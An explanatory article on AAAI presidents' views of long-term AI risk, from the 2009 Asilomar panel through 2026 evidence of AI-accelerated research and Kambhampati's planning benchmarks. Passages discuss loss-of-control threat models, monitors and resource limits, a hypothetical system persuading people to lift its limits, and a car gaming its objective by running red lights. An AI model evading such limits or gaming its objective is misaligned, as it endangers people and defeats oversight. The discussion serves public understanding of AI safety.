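# What AAAI presidents have said about AI risk, from Eric Horvitz to Francesca Rossi

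## The AAAI presidency and its 2009 panel on the long-term future of AI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the main scientific society for AI researchers. It began in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and it organises conferences, publishes a magazine and awards grants. Its members elect senior researchers as presidents. Several presidents who served between 2007 and 2025 have publicly discussed long-term risk, meaning possible harm from AI systems much more capable than those in use at the time. They disagree about whether people could lose control of such systems, how capable existing systems are, and what to do.

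Much of the argument depends on three terms. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems design more capable successors, which do the same in turn, so capability rises very fast. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, according to The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). People could lose control of a system without an intelligence explosion, and they might recover from the loss, in which case it would not be an existential catastrophe.

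### How the presidency works

Under AAAI's bylaws, a nominating committee proposes one or more candidates for president-elect, and regular members, but not student members, vote. The winner spends two years as president-elect, then automatically becomes president for two years and past president for two more. The election rules contain nothing about candidates' opinions, so a president's views on AI risk are weak evidence of what the members think.

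A president's opinion does not bind the society either. The president is its principal executive officer, but the Executive Council, made up of twelve elected councillors, the officers and the committee chairs, holds the corporate powers. An essay or interview is therefore a personal statement unless the society adopts it. The same applies to a joint letter on AI's benefits and risks that nineteen past, serving and incoming presidents signed during Francesca Rossi's term. AAAI published it with a note that the views were those of the signatories and not necessarily of their institutions.

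The presidents from 2007 to 2025, with the terms that AAAI gives in its list of past officers, were:

| President | Term | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Horvitz | 2007–2009 | Microsoft |
| Martha Pollack | 2009–2010 | University of Michigan, later Cornell University |
| Henry Kautz | 2010–2012 | University of Rochester |
| Manuela Veloso | 2012–2014 | Carnegie Mellon University, later JPMorgan Chase |
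| Thomas Dietterich | 2014–2016 | Oregon State University |
| Subbarao Kambhampati | 2016–2018 | Arizona State University |
| Yolanda Gil | 2018–2020 | University of Southern California |
| Bart Selman | 2020–2022 | Cornell University |
| Francesca Rossi | 2022–2025 | IBM |

Pollack served one year and Rossi three, rather than the usual two. Stephen Smith of Carnegie Mellon succeeded Rossi and is now president, according to AAAI's list of officers.

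Three of the nine have said little or nothing individually about long-term risk. Pollack appears to have made no public statement about it. In her April 2025 talk on AI, which concerned higher education, she urged universities to embrace the technology to win back trust (The Dartmouth, *Former Cornell president Martha Pollack ’79 urges universities to embrace artificial intelligence*, 2025). Kautz spoke on a 2013 conference panel titled "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?", where the speakers argued about whether humanity ever faces existential threats, but *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013), a fellow speaker's recollection, attributes no position to him. Veloso's closest statement is a prediction that people and intelligent systems will become inseparable, continually exchanging information and goals, which she called "symbiotic autonomy" in an interview with Brandom (2016), *Humanity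 and AI will be inseparable*. All three signed the joint letter, which lists errors, bias, privacy, bad actors and jobs among its concerns but does not mention losing control.

### The panel that Horvitz commissioned

In 2008, while president of AAAI, Horvitz commissioned the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. He chaired it with Selman, who became president himself twelve years later. The panel was largely a response to claims from outside the field. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and others were predicting a "singularity", a point at which machines smarter than people would bring change too rapid to foresee. Horvitz told The New York Times that AAAI would have had to assess such claims sooner or later, and he compared their appeal to that of the Rapture in Christian belief.

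AAAI asked the panel to consider whether and when computers might reach or surpass human-level abilities, and to review and respond to concerns about loss of human control. AAAI also asked it to weigh guidelines for research and policies to constrain the behaviour of autonomous systems. The panel's report was to address "the myths and potential realities" of anxieties about the long term.

The panel had 25 members, including its chairs. Among them were Dietterich, Veloso and four former AAAI presidents: Barbara Grosz, Alan Mackworth, Tom Mitchell and David Waltz. Nearly a third of the members had led AAAI or would go on to lead it. The philosophers Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noted that nobody came from machine ethics, the field that studies how to build moral constraints into machines. The panel was thus good evidence of what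 prominent AI researchers believed in 2009, but much weaker evidence of how well their beliefs would have withstood criticism from people who had worked on the problem.

Members divided into three subgroups and talked by email and telephone for several months before meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California. AAAI dates the meeting to 21–22 February 2009, though the *Times* gave 25 February. The proceedings were private. The chairs and six other members, including Dietterich, presented highlights at a public session in Pasadena on 15 July, listed in the IJCAI programme as *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report of a few pages, appeared in August.

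### What the subgroups concluded

David McAllester chaired the subgroup on pace, concerns and control, which handled the question of catastrophe. Its members read earlier work on the intelligence explosion and on rules for governing autonomous systems, some of which the chairs compared to formal versions of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. The members expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and the singularity, and also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They thought the public, novelists and futurists focused on radical outcomes and overlooked the ordinary opportunities and difficulties of using AI. They suggested that researchers explain to outsiders why the radical outcomes were unlikely and direct attention back to problems people could act on sooner.

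Yet the subgroup also asked for research on better methods for "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", to minimise unexpected outcomes. Verifying a system in this sense means establishing what it can and cannot do across a range of situations, while ordinary testing covers only the cases someone thought to try. Some members also wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of the forms it might take. Horvitz and Selman wrote that such work would probably improve understanding of how likely each form was and what risks it carried.

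McAllester, who chaired this subgroup, did not share the scepticism. He told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that computers would definitely outthink people eventually and might do so within a couple of decades. Fortnow's post *The Singularity* (2009), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the two milestones McAllester expected. The first was easy conversation with computers, which people would notice when automated help systems became genuinely helpful. The second was an "AI chain reaction", or intelligence explosion, in which a computer repeatedly bootstraps itself into a better version. Fortnow disagreed because he thought human self-awareness and reasoning go beyond anything a machine can do. The interim report does not include McAllester's forecast or a count of the members who shared it.

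Milind Tambe chaired a subgroup that AAAI had named for the "nature and timing" of disruptive advances. In the interim report, it became a subgroup on shorter-term challenges, and the chairs gave no timing estimates. The subgroup's members recommended more work on using AI to protect privacy and on smooth handovers between automated reasoning and human control. They also wanted machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties to the people working with them.

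This subgroup's most concrete warning was that criminals, organisations or hostile governments might build malware that learned about its targets over a long period, drawing on more and more sources of information, and then acted against them in secret. The chairs knew of no such case, but still thought it wise to invest in security, cryptography and intrusion detection "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Members discussed related possibilities with the *Times*, including a speech synthesiser that could pass for a human being and software that mined personal information from smartphones. The panel also favoured research on loss of control, but unlike with misuse, it paired that research with a campaign of reassurance.

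Waltz's subgroup on ethical and legal questions looked at systems that might one day make or advise on high-stakes decisions about medical treatment or weapons targeting. It asked whether existing law could assign liability when an autonomous system caused harm that nobody had foreseen. It also discussed machines that display moods and appear to care for people while feeling nothing. The subgroup mainly concluded that these questions needed more research, with ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars taking part.

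### The comparison with 1975

The choice of Asilomar was partly symbolic. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new way to splice genetic material from different organisms. They had already halted certain experiments, and the meeting produced guidelines under which the work could resume. Horvitz and Selman said the symbolism extended only to their admiration for the social responsibility of that episode and their hope of writing an equally crisp and readable report.

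Their reason was the pace of progress. The biologists had urgently needed to respond to a sudden advance, in the middle of a moratorium. AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its own researchers often found the pace disappointing. The chairs did see applications reaching the real world faster and toolkits giving sophisticated methods to developers outside research. But some panelists thought it was non-experts who felt the urgency, stirred up by books and films about the singularity.

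Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, told the *Times* he drew a different lesson from it, that scientists should engage the public early, before the sides become as entrenched as they had over genetically modified food. On that view, slow progress is a reason to start the public discussion while there is still time.

In later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman drew another contrast with 1975 that does not depend on the pace of progress. The DNA experiments had posed immediate risks to researchers and the population, and physical containment did much to address them. AI has no equivalent. Selman suggested that researchers could agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, would be much harder because they have so many other uses. This contrast has held up better than the first, which relied on progress being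 slow. Selman reported in the same slides that, five years after the panel, progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically and many researchers had changed their minds.

### Reassurance without an argument

The interim report is weakest on the question that had prompted the panel. The chairs recommended "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", but the report gives no argument for the panel's view that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. The remarks about disappointing progress come closest, but they bear more on when such a thing might happen than on whether it could. Some members also thought the term needed a better definition, and the chairs expected future technical work to clarify the likelihood. It is hard to see how a group in that position could also be ready to tell the public that the likelihood was low.

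Two commentators replied when the report reappeared in a book on the singularity, as Horvitz and Selman (2012), *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The AI researcher Itamar Arel thought the report reflected the field's disappointment, since researchers who had waited decades for a breakthrough had come to think of AI in terms of the narrow systems they already had. He argued that a breakthrough could still come fairly soon, possibly through neuroscience or deep learning. He wanted people to assume that human-level AI was plausible and to ask how long they would be able to control it, and he warned that dismissing such scenarios could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Arel did not show that the panel was wrong about the odds, but a catastrophic outcome that nobody can rule out deserves study even at a low probability. Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and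 novelist who had popularised the idea of the singularity, was milder. He agreed with the panel that collaboration between people and machines was important, and remarked that talk of the singularity was only partly about avoiding disaster.

The full report, which might reasonably have contained the reasoning missing from the interim summary, seems never to have appeared. The *Times* had reported that one was expected before the end of 2009. In August 2009 the chairs wrote that the final report had "not yet been issued", and the 2012 reprint still carried that sentence. As of 2026, AAAI's page on the panel has the chairs' interim report and the slides from the July 2009 briefing, but no final report.

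### The One Hundred Year Study at Stanford

Horvitz followed the panel with a long-term study at Stanford University, commonly called AI100. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) explained that many of the panel's topics were too large for a single sitting, and that he wanted a programme that could return to them over a century and build up an archive. He approached Stanford early in 2014, and it accepted the proposal that June. Every five years, a standing committee with rotating membership recruits a study panel, which spends a year assessing how AI is developing and affecting society, then publishes a report. Grosz, a member of the 2009 panel, chaired the standing committee. In *A Moment in Time for AI*, Horvitz (2024) recounted that the study has an endowment meant to last as long as Stanford does, and that its projects include the AI Index, a yearly survey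 of AI's capabilities and influence.

Loss of control was one of eighteen topics Horvitz proposed for the study, alongside privacy, warfare, criminal uses and the economy. He expected that delays in putting useful AI to work, which lead to deaths in fields such as healthcare, would continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced, and he worried that premature anxiety might slow or stop valuable research. The 2009 report had offered a verdict, but in the 2014 document Horvitz asked whether a dangerous superintelligence, an AI system far beyond people at nearly all intellectual tasks, was possible, how it might arise, and what research would help. He wrote that studies could calm people by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible, or guide efforts to make them less likely.

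## Whether AI could escape human control: Horvitz, Dietterich and Selman

A year after Horvitz put those questions to Stanford, he answered some of them with Dietterich, then president of AAAI. In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) urged computer scientists to keep investigating how people might lose control of machine intelligence "via any pathway", even if the risks looked very small and far off. They gave priority to nearer problems because people were starting to rely on AI for high-stakes decisions, and they sorted these problems into five classes: bugs, cyberattacks, misunderstood instructions, handovers between people and machines, and economic effects.

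### The car told to hurry

All software has bugs, but it is especially hard to guarantee the behaviour of an AI system that has learned from data, and the system will meet situations nobody foresaw. Dietterich and Horvitz suggested a layer of self-monitoring, in which a second process compares the system's behaviour with the designer's intentions and intervenes or raises an alarm when the two differ. Attackers could also corrupt the training data, or the preferences that guide the system's choices. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted confidence that AI could survive large-scale attacks before anyone put it in charge of high-stakes decisions.

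Dietterich and Horvitz named the problem of misunderstood instructions after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. A passenger might tell a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible. If travel time were the car's only measure of success, it would drive at 125 mph rather than the speed limit and disregard the danger to pedestrians, which the passenger never mentioned. Engineers could forbid speeding, but the car might then run red lights to save time, and if that were forbidden too, drive on the pavement. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted the system to work out what the passenger meant. It should consider whether most people would find the behaviour normal or reasonable, stop to "ask for directions" when unsure, and always remain open to feedback. They thought many stories about out-of-control superintelligence were variations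 on this problem.

Their remedy depends on the car asking at the right times. Dietterich had called deciding when to ask the main challenge for machines that consult people on difficult decisions, according to notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell, *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014). The example also treats loss of control as a failure of communication. A system could understand the passenger perfectly and still pursue a different goal that it had acquired in training. Being "always open for feedback" would rule that out, but Dietterich and Horvitz did not explain how to build a very capable system that stays open to correction.

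Handing control back to a person also carries risks. Some airline accidents happened when pilots took over from an autopilot without understanding the situation in detail, and a driver who has stopped watching the road would have the same problem. AI might help by predicting when a person will need to take over and giving them the critical information. Dietterich and Horvitz also cited evidence that automation was partly responsible for the growing gap between output per person and median wages, and they looked to economic policy to address it.

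They also described how AI could cause disaster without being superintelligent. An autonomous system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks" if someone gave it access to large weapons systems, much of the world's financial markets, or devices that can synthesise billions of biologically active molecules. This is one of the article's strongest points because it does not depend on a forecast of how quickly AI will advance.

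### Whether complexity rules out an intelligence explosion

Dietterich and Horvitz offered one technical argument against an intelligence explosion. They wrote, in a single sentence, that such a process conflicts with what researchers know about how computational complexity limits algorithms for learning and reasoning. They acknowledged that nobody had explored the possibility deeply in formal work.

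In the essay *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Dietterich (2015) pointed out that nearly all interesting reasoning problems, such as finding the best strategy in a game or proving a theorem, are NP-hard. As far as anyone knows, the time needed to solve such a problem grows exponentially with its size. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If designing a better AI were like this, each generation would need vastly more computing power for a modest gain, and progress would gradually stop.

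But NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Some instances of an NP-hard problem are probably intractable, but the ones people need to solve may not be. Airlines schedule crews and engineers check chip designs every day, though both tasks are NP-hard in general, because real cases have structure to exploit and a good answer is often enough. The same limits presumably apply to human brains, so they don't show that human ability is near the maximum, and an intelligence explosion could leave people far behind even if it eventually stalled.

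Dietterich accepted much of this. He wrote that progress in algorithms generally comes from finding "simplifying structure" that avoids exponential growth in computation, and that an intelligence explosion would require a system to find such structure repeatedly. He did not think researchers had run out of it. Right after making their complexity argument, he and Horvitz also allowed that self-design "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies". The argument gives a reason to expect diminishing returns at some point, but no reason to expect them before machines overtake people.

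In the essay, Dietterich broke an intelligence explosion into four steps, in which a system runs experiments on the world, discovers simplifying structures, designs new algorithms and devices that exploit them, and grants those devices the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. He thought experimentation and automated design were already feasible, and he saw danger only in granting autonomy and resources. He said people who compared AI to a nuclear chain reaction were imagining a "Smartonium" that explodes once enough of it is in one place. He believed an intelligence explosion would instead require someone to build this very specific kind of system.

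Dietterich therefore proposed limiting the resources an automated designer can give its creations. Some people had objected that a devious system could persuade people to lift the limits. He replied that engineers restrict untested devices every day and find it easy. His answer is fair when an engineer wants to keep the restrictions, but less convincing when a company would profit by loosening them.

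A year earlier he had given a partly different reason. GiveWell recorded that he did not rule out runaway self-improvement but saw no evidence that it was likely, in part because learning systems ran out of memory. CALO, a US military research project whose alumni later developed Apple's Siri, could run for about a week before it filled its disks. This limit on the systems of the time was unlikely to be permanent.

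### Earlier and blunter statements

Both men had sounded more dismissive at the start of 2015. *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), an earlier version of their article, appeared on a computing research blog on 26 January. It said that AI doomsday scenarios "belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". Some readers reported this as a dismissal of existential risk, while others complained of selective quotation. In the October article, the pair dropped the line and asked for deeper study of superintelligence and of "even temporary losses of control".

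Horvitz was even blunter in a video marking his receipt of an AAAI prize. He said of the fear of losing control of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen", a remark quoted in the BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*. He based this on a prediction that people would be "very proactive" in how they fielded AI, rather than on the technical limits he and Dietterich cited later that year.

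### Why Selman became more concerned

Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel with Horvitz, gave several reasons for the change of mood since the panel in slides for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology. The main one was that machines had begun to see and hear. For more than fifty years, researchers had built methods for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that something else would supply the perceptual input. Even Stanley, the robot car of 2005, had driven around "blind", in Selman's words. He expected that combining working perception with these existing methods would be "a game changer".

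He also pointed out that deep learning's core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. By the time these were available, many researchers had given up on neural networks, and the field did not predict their success. This weakens the 2009 panel's reliance on the field's disappointing pace, since an idea that had stalled for decades succeeded once the hardware was good enough. Selman still saw large unknowns. One was common sense, which a reader needs to tell whether the ball or the table was made of Styrofoam in "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam."

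Selman preferred to build safeguards into AI systems because bans on the underlying technology looked so difficult. Researchers might prove that a system's behaviour stays within set bounds, or have a separate AI module monitor it as it runs. The second approach closely resembles the self-monitoring that Dietterich and Horvitz proposed. Selman noted that proving the bounds hold is difficult because nobody can fully describe a new or unpredictable environment in advance.

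### What they signed in 2023

In March 2023 Selman endorsed a much more drastic measure. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that he signed, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May, and the institute listed Selman third among the prominent signatories, as a past president of AAAI. The signatories asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", a subject the AAAI leaders' letter of the same year did not mention.

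Selman and the other signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the pause developing shared safety protocols, which is close to the safeguards he had favoured in his earlier slides. But he now supported halting some work until the protocols were ready.

Selman and Horvitz both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published later in 2023. Its signatories hold that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. None of the other seven presidents from Horvitz to Rossi appears in an October 2024 copy of the list, but the copy ends with a button for more names and may be incomplete. It includes two other members of the 2009 panel: Alan Mackworth, an earlier AAAI president, and David McAllester, who chaired the panel's subgroup on loss of control.

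People who signed this statement publicly supported treating extinction from AI as a serious policy concern. The statement gives no probability, mechanism or date, and signing it commits nobody to a pause. Horvitz could have signed without abandoning his 2015 view that people will probably keep control, since even a small chance of extinction might deserve priority. A missing name is even weaker evidence of someone's views, because the person may have disagreed, disliked the wording or never received an invitation.

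### Dietterich's objection to the AI Impacts survey

Dietterich read the questions in an October 2023 survey of AI researchers and declined to take part, as he explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the future of AI, had invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 responded. Half of the respondents who were asked put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or more.

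He objected that many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task, an assumption not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis" and wanted funders to pay for research on each risk and benefit instead. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She did not want the topic to crowd out others.

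The survey's own results support Dietterich's doubt that respondents analyzed the questions carefully. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. They gave the automation of every occupation the same chance only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Dietterich's complaint about assumptions is less persuasive. It is legitimate to ask what would follow if such a machine were built, and the answer misleads only readers who forget that it is conditional.

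The survey results also support Grace's reason for asking. Respondents considered an argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Other answers were more cautious. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of matching them. Still, the answers show that the field does not share the 2009 panel's "overall skepticism".

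Dietterich's research concerns systems that fail when they meet something new. He told GiveWell that he was working on giving machines models of their own competence, so that they could anticipate and avoid situations too complex for them. In a video accompanying the 2015 Communications of the ACM article *Rise of Concerns about AI*, he gave the example of a medical system whose patient has a new disease, and called robustness to such "unknown unknowns" the big challenge. He expanded on this in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an article based on his presidential address, which distinguished uncertainties that a system can represent and reason about from aspects of the world that its models leave out, and reviewed eight lines of research on coping with them.

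The programme follows from his view of the danger. He told Oregon State University in 2015 that the biggest risk was that complex algorithms "may not always work", and that engineers should build systems that function safely even when their AI components make errors. Such research is useful even if no one ever builds a superintelligence. It would offer less protection against a system that reliably pursues the wrong goal, which is what most worries people who fear loss of control.

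### Horvitz since 2024

By June 2024, Horvitz was writing less confidently about how well researchers understood their own systems. He had spent much of his career on methods based on probability and utility theory, whose workings a designer can follow. He wrote that the capabilities of neural networks were emerging faster than researchers' understanding of them, and that much of how the models operate "remains a mystery". After seeing how an early version of GPT-4 behaved in August 2022, he sought permission to share the confidential model with experts in other disciplines.

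He named biosecurity, the integrity of information, fairness, reliability, privacy and security as recognised risks, and he argued for regulation as well as research. He described himself as "cautious and concerned" about how people might use AI. The essay does not mention extinction or superintelligence, even though he had signed the extinction statement a year earlier, and the Center for AI Safety still displayed his name in January 2026. His stated worries are mostly about misuse, unreliable systems and social disruption. But it is hard to be proactive about behaviour that nobody can predict, so his admission that researchers do not understand these models weakens the confidence he expressed in 2015.

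### The evidence of 2026

In 2009 and 2015 the presidents could only speculate about AI improving AI, but researchers can now measure some of it. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the AI developer Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the old rate. Its staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI was adding almost as much progress each month as Anthropic had previously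 made in a month.

The estimate is uncertain. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could speed up rival developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) cautioned that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work. But METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

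METR's finding weakens the 2009 panel's reassurances more than it weakens the 2015 article. Dietterich and Horvitz had allowed for jumps in competence, and an explosion would require the rate of progress to keep climbing, not just to double. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away, but conceded that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. One of Dietterich's premises no longer holds. In 2015 he was reassured that hardly anyone used AI to design new algorithms, but Anthropic now does so as part of building its models. Safety therefore depends more on the safeguard he thought mattered most, limits on the autonomy and resources that people grant to such systems.

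Faster progress does not by itself mean people are losing control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

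## Whether language models can reason: Kambhampati

Subbarao Kambhampati, who succeeded Dietterich as president in 2016, has concentrated on what existing AI systems can do. He is a professor at Arizona State University who studies automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal. In recent years he has persistently criticised the idea that large language models (LLMs) can reason. An LLM is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then usually trained further to follow instructions.

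Kambhampati has argued at length that LLMs cannot reason or plan on their own, though his emphasis shifted once reasoning models appeared. This claim is separate from the claims that extinction warnings are misplaced or that AI carries no serious risk. As president he called talk of superintelligence a distraction, which comes close to saying that extinction warnings are misplaced. But he does not think AI is harmless, and he was already warning about other dangers in 2017.

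### Superintelligence as a distraction

In June 2017, halfway through his term, Kambhampati told ASU News (*ASU professor*, 2017) that Elon Musk had started a "trend of AI fears" and that Stephen Hawking had joined in. He did not share their pessimism, but he expected AI to eliminate some professions, including well-paid ones such as radiology, and doubted that new jobs would necessarily replace them. He also wanted researchers to make sure AI did not worsen bias, the concentration of wealth or social alienation.

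He was harsher in an interview on the podcast Voices in AI during his presidency. He called the fascination with superintelligence and robots taking over "a huge distraction", and he saw no technical basis for the "fearmongering". He thought it more urgent to deal with job losses and to make automated decisions accountable, for example through European rules on explaining them. Still, he respected "the fact that a few people should be thinking about" superintelligence.

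Kambhampati did not rule out machines matching people. When asked whether a computer might write a symphony, he said he knew of no theoretical reason why it couldn't. But he doubted that human-level AI would come soon. AAAI had polled its elected fellows on when it might arrive, and he gave the median answer as roughly 50 to 75 years. He also saw no reason to think that Musk, who was raising the alarm, had technical expertise or foresight that others lacked.

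Both reasons are weaker now. The AI Impacts survey's even-odds date of 2047 is about twenty years before the start of the fellows' range, although the two surveys asked different questions. People inside the field are now raising the alarm too. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views. Coxon can't be dismissed as an outsider, though experts can be wrong about the future too. Kambhampati may have changed his mind since 2017.

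By 2023 he was most worried about persuasive falsehood. In *Beauty, lies & ChatGPT*, a column in The Hill early that year, he called ChatGPT "afactual" because it produces a plausible continuation of the prompt, which may not be true. People have long treated good writing as a sign of reliable content, and he thought LLMs meant they no longer could. He urged companies not to rush such systems into autonomous use. That spring he warned that AI could spread disinformation persuasively, according to *What Exactly Are the Dangers Posed by A.I.?*, a summary by his university's Fulton Schools of Engineering. He also helped draft the AAAI leaders' letter that spring.

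He had described the underlying problem on the podcast. When a person does a task well, others can guess what else that person can do and how they are likely to fail, but such guesses are unreliable for machines. An image classifier that correctly sorts images into thousands of categories might label a school bus an ostrich after someone adds noise too faint for people to see. Much of his later work on LLMs concerns the same mistake of seeing one impressive ability and assuming that others come with it.

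### Blocksworld in disguise

Kambhampati's technical case starts from the view that LLMs produce text by approximate retrieval, reassembling patterns from their training data without working anything out. In the abstract of the ThinkND talk *Can LLMs Reason and Plan?*, he called LLMs "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model is a simple program that predicts the next word from the few words before it. On this view, a correct plan does not show that a model can plan, because its training data may have included many similar plans. A better test would keep the logic of a problem but remove the familiar words.

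Blocksworld, a standard exercise in planning research, makes this possible. A robot hand moves one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block d sits on block c, c is on the table, block a has nothing on it, and the goal is to put c on a. The hand must take d off c, put d down, pick up c and place it on a.

*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem disguised by replacing every term. The goal is that object c should "crave" object a, where "craves" means "is on". "Province" means that a block has nothing on top of it, "planet" that it is on the table, "harmony" that the hand is empty, and "pain" that the hand is holding a block.

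| Plain action | Disguised action | What must be true first | What becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack d from c | Feast d from c | d craves c, province d, harmony | pain d, province c |
| Put down d | Succumb d | pain d | planet d, province d, harmony |
| Pick up c | Attack c | planet c, province c, harmony | pain c |
| Stack c on a | Overcome c from a | pain c, province a | c craves a, province c, harmony |

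Each action also cancels whatever it makes false. Feasting d from c, for instance, ends harmony, because the hand is now full.

The prompt states the rules, so a solver needs no outside knowledge of feasting or harmony. It can work backward from the goal, which is for c to crave a. Only "overcome" achieves that, and it requires pain c, which requires attacking c, which requires province c, and so on back to the starting position. A conventional planning program doesn't use the meanings of the labels, so both versions are the same problem to it. People would probably find the disguised version harder, so a modest drop in a model's score would prove little. But a patient person with a pencil could still solve it, so if a model's score collapses, its success on the plain version probably depended on familiar words.

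Kambhampati's group built such problems into a benchmark. *PlanBench* (2022) reports the first tests, in which GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT-3 did best at handling restated goals, but even GPT-4 fell short on most of the Blocksworld tests. The group concluded that LLMs were "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change". Ordinary LLMs continued to do poorly on the disguised problems.

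In September 2024 the group tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (an LLM trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers). *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that o1 solved 41.6% of 600 disguised problems when the prompt included a worked example. With randomised names and no example, it solved 37.3%. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved every problem in both sets, taking about a quarter of a second per problem, while o1 averaged 82 seconds on the first set and 111 on the second.

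These scores show that o1 was an unreliable planner, but they are also evidence against the idea that it was only retrieving. Text about stacking blocks could not have helped it when the names were randomised, and guessing rarely produces a correct plan when one wrong step makes the whole plan fail. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, found the four-step plan in the table above after generating pages of text. The o1 scores are more than two years old and don't show what the models of 2026 can do.

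Kambhampati's framing also changed. In January 2025 he discussed what Machine Learning Street Talk's *Subbarao Kambhampati* (2025) calls "fractal intelligence", in which models sometimes work brilliantly and then fail unpredictably. This position is more defensible than saying they cannot reason at all. By September he was giving a talk titled "(How) Do LLMs Reason?". Its abstract, in Harvey Mudd College's *CS Colloquium* (2025), treats planning as the weakness of earlier LLMs, then turns to the techniques behind reasoning models.

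### Letting a separate program check the plan

Kambhampati's remedy, LLM-Modulo, pairs the LLM with a verifier, a separate program that checks whether a plan or proof is correct. The LLM guesses a plan, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. If the verifier can identify what went wrong, the system passes that information back to the LLM, which tries again.

In the blocks example, the LLM might propose picking up c first. The verifier would reject this because d is still on top of c, and it could report the reason. The next proposal might begin by removing d. If the verifier is sound, meaning it never accepts a wrong plan, every plan the combined system approves is correct, however poor the LLM's guesses were. But soundness doesn't guarantee an answer, because the LLM may never propose a correct plan.

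A conventional planner handles Blocksworld well on its own. LLM-Modulo is more useful when nobody has listed all the options and a model's broad knowledge can suggest some. Kambhampati and colleagues warn that letting an LLM check its own work is known to cause problems. They have also extended LLM-Modulo to agents, which are systems that use software tools while working on a task.

The verifier limits how much safety the scheme can provide. A program can use a few rules to check whether a stack of blocks is legal, but no comparable program can determine whether a business plan will harm somebody or whether an agent's code serves its user's real interests. In such cases developers would have to rely on partial checks, such as blocking certain actions, and the guarantee would cover only what those checks test.

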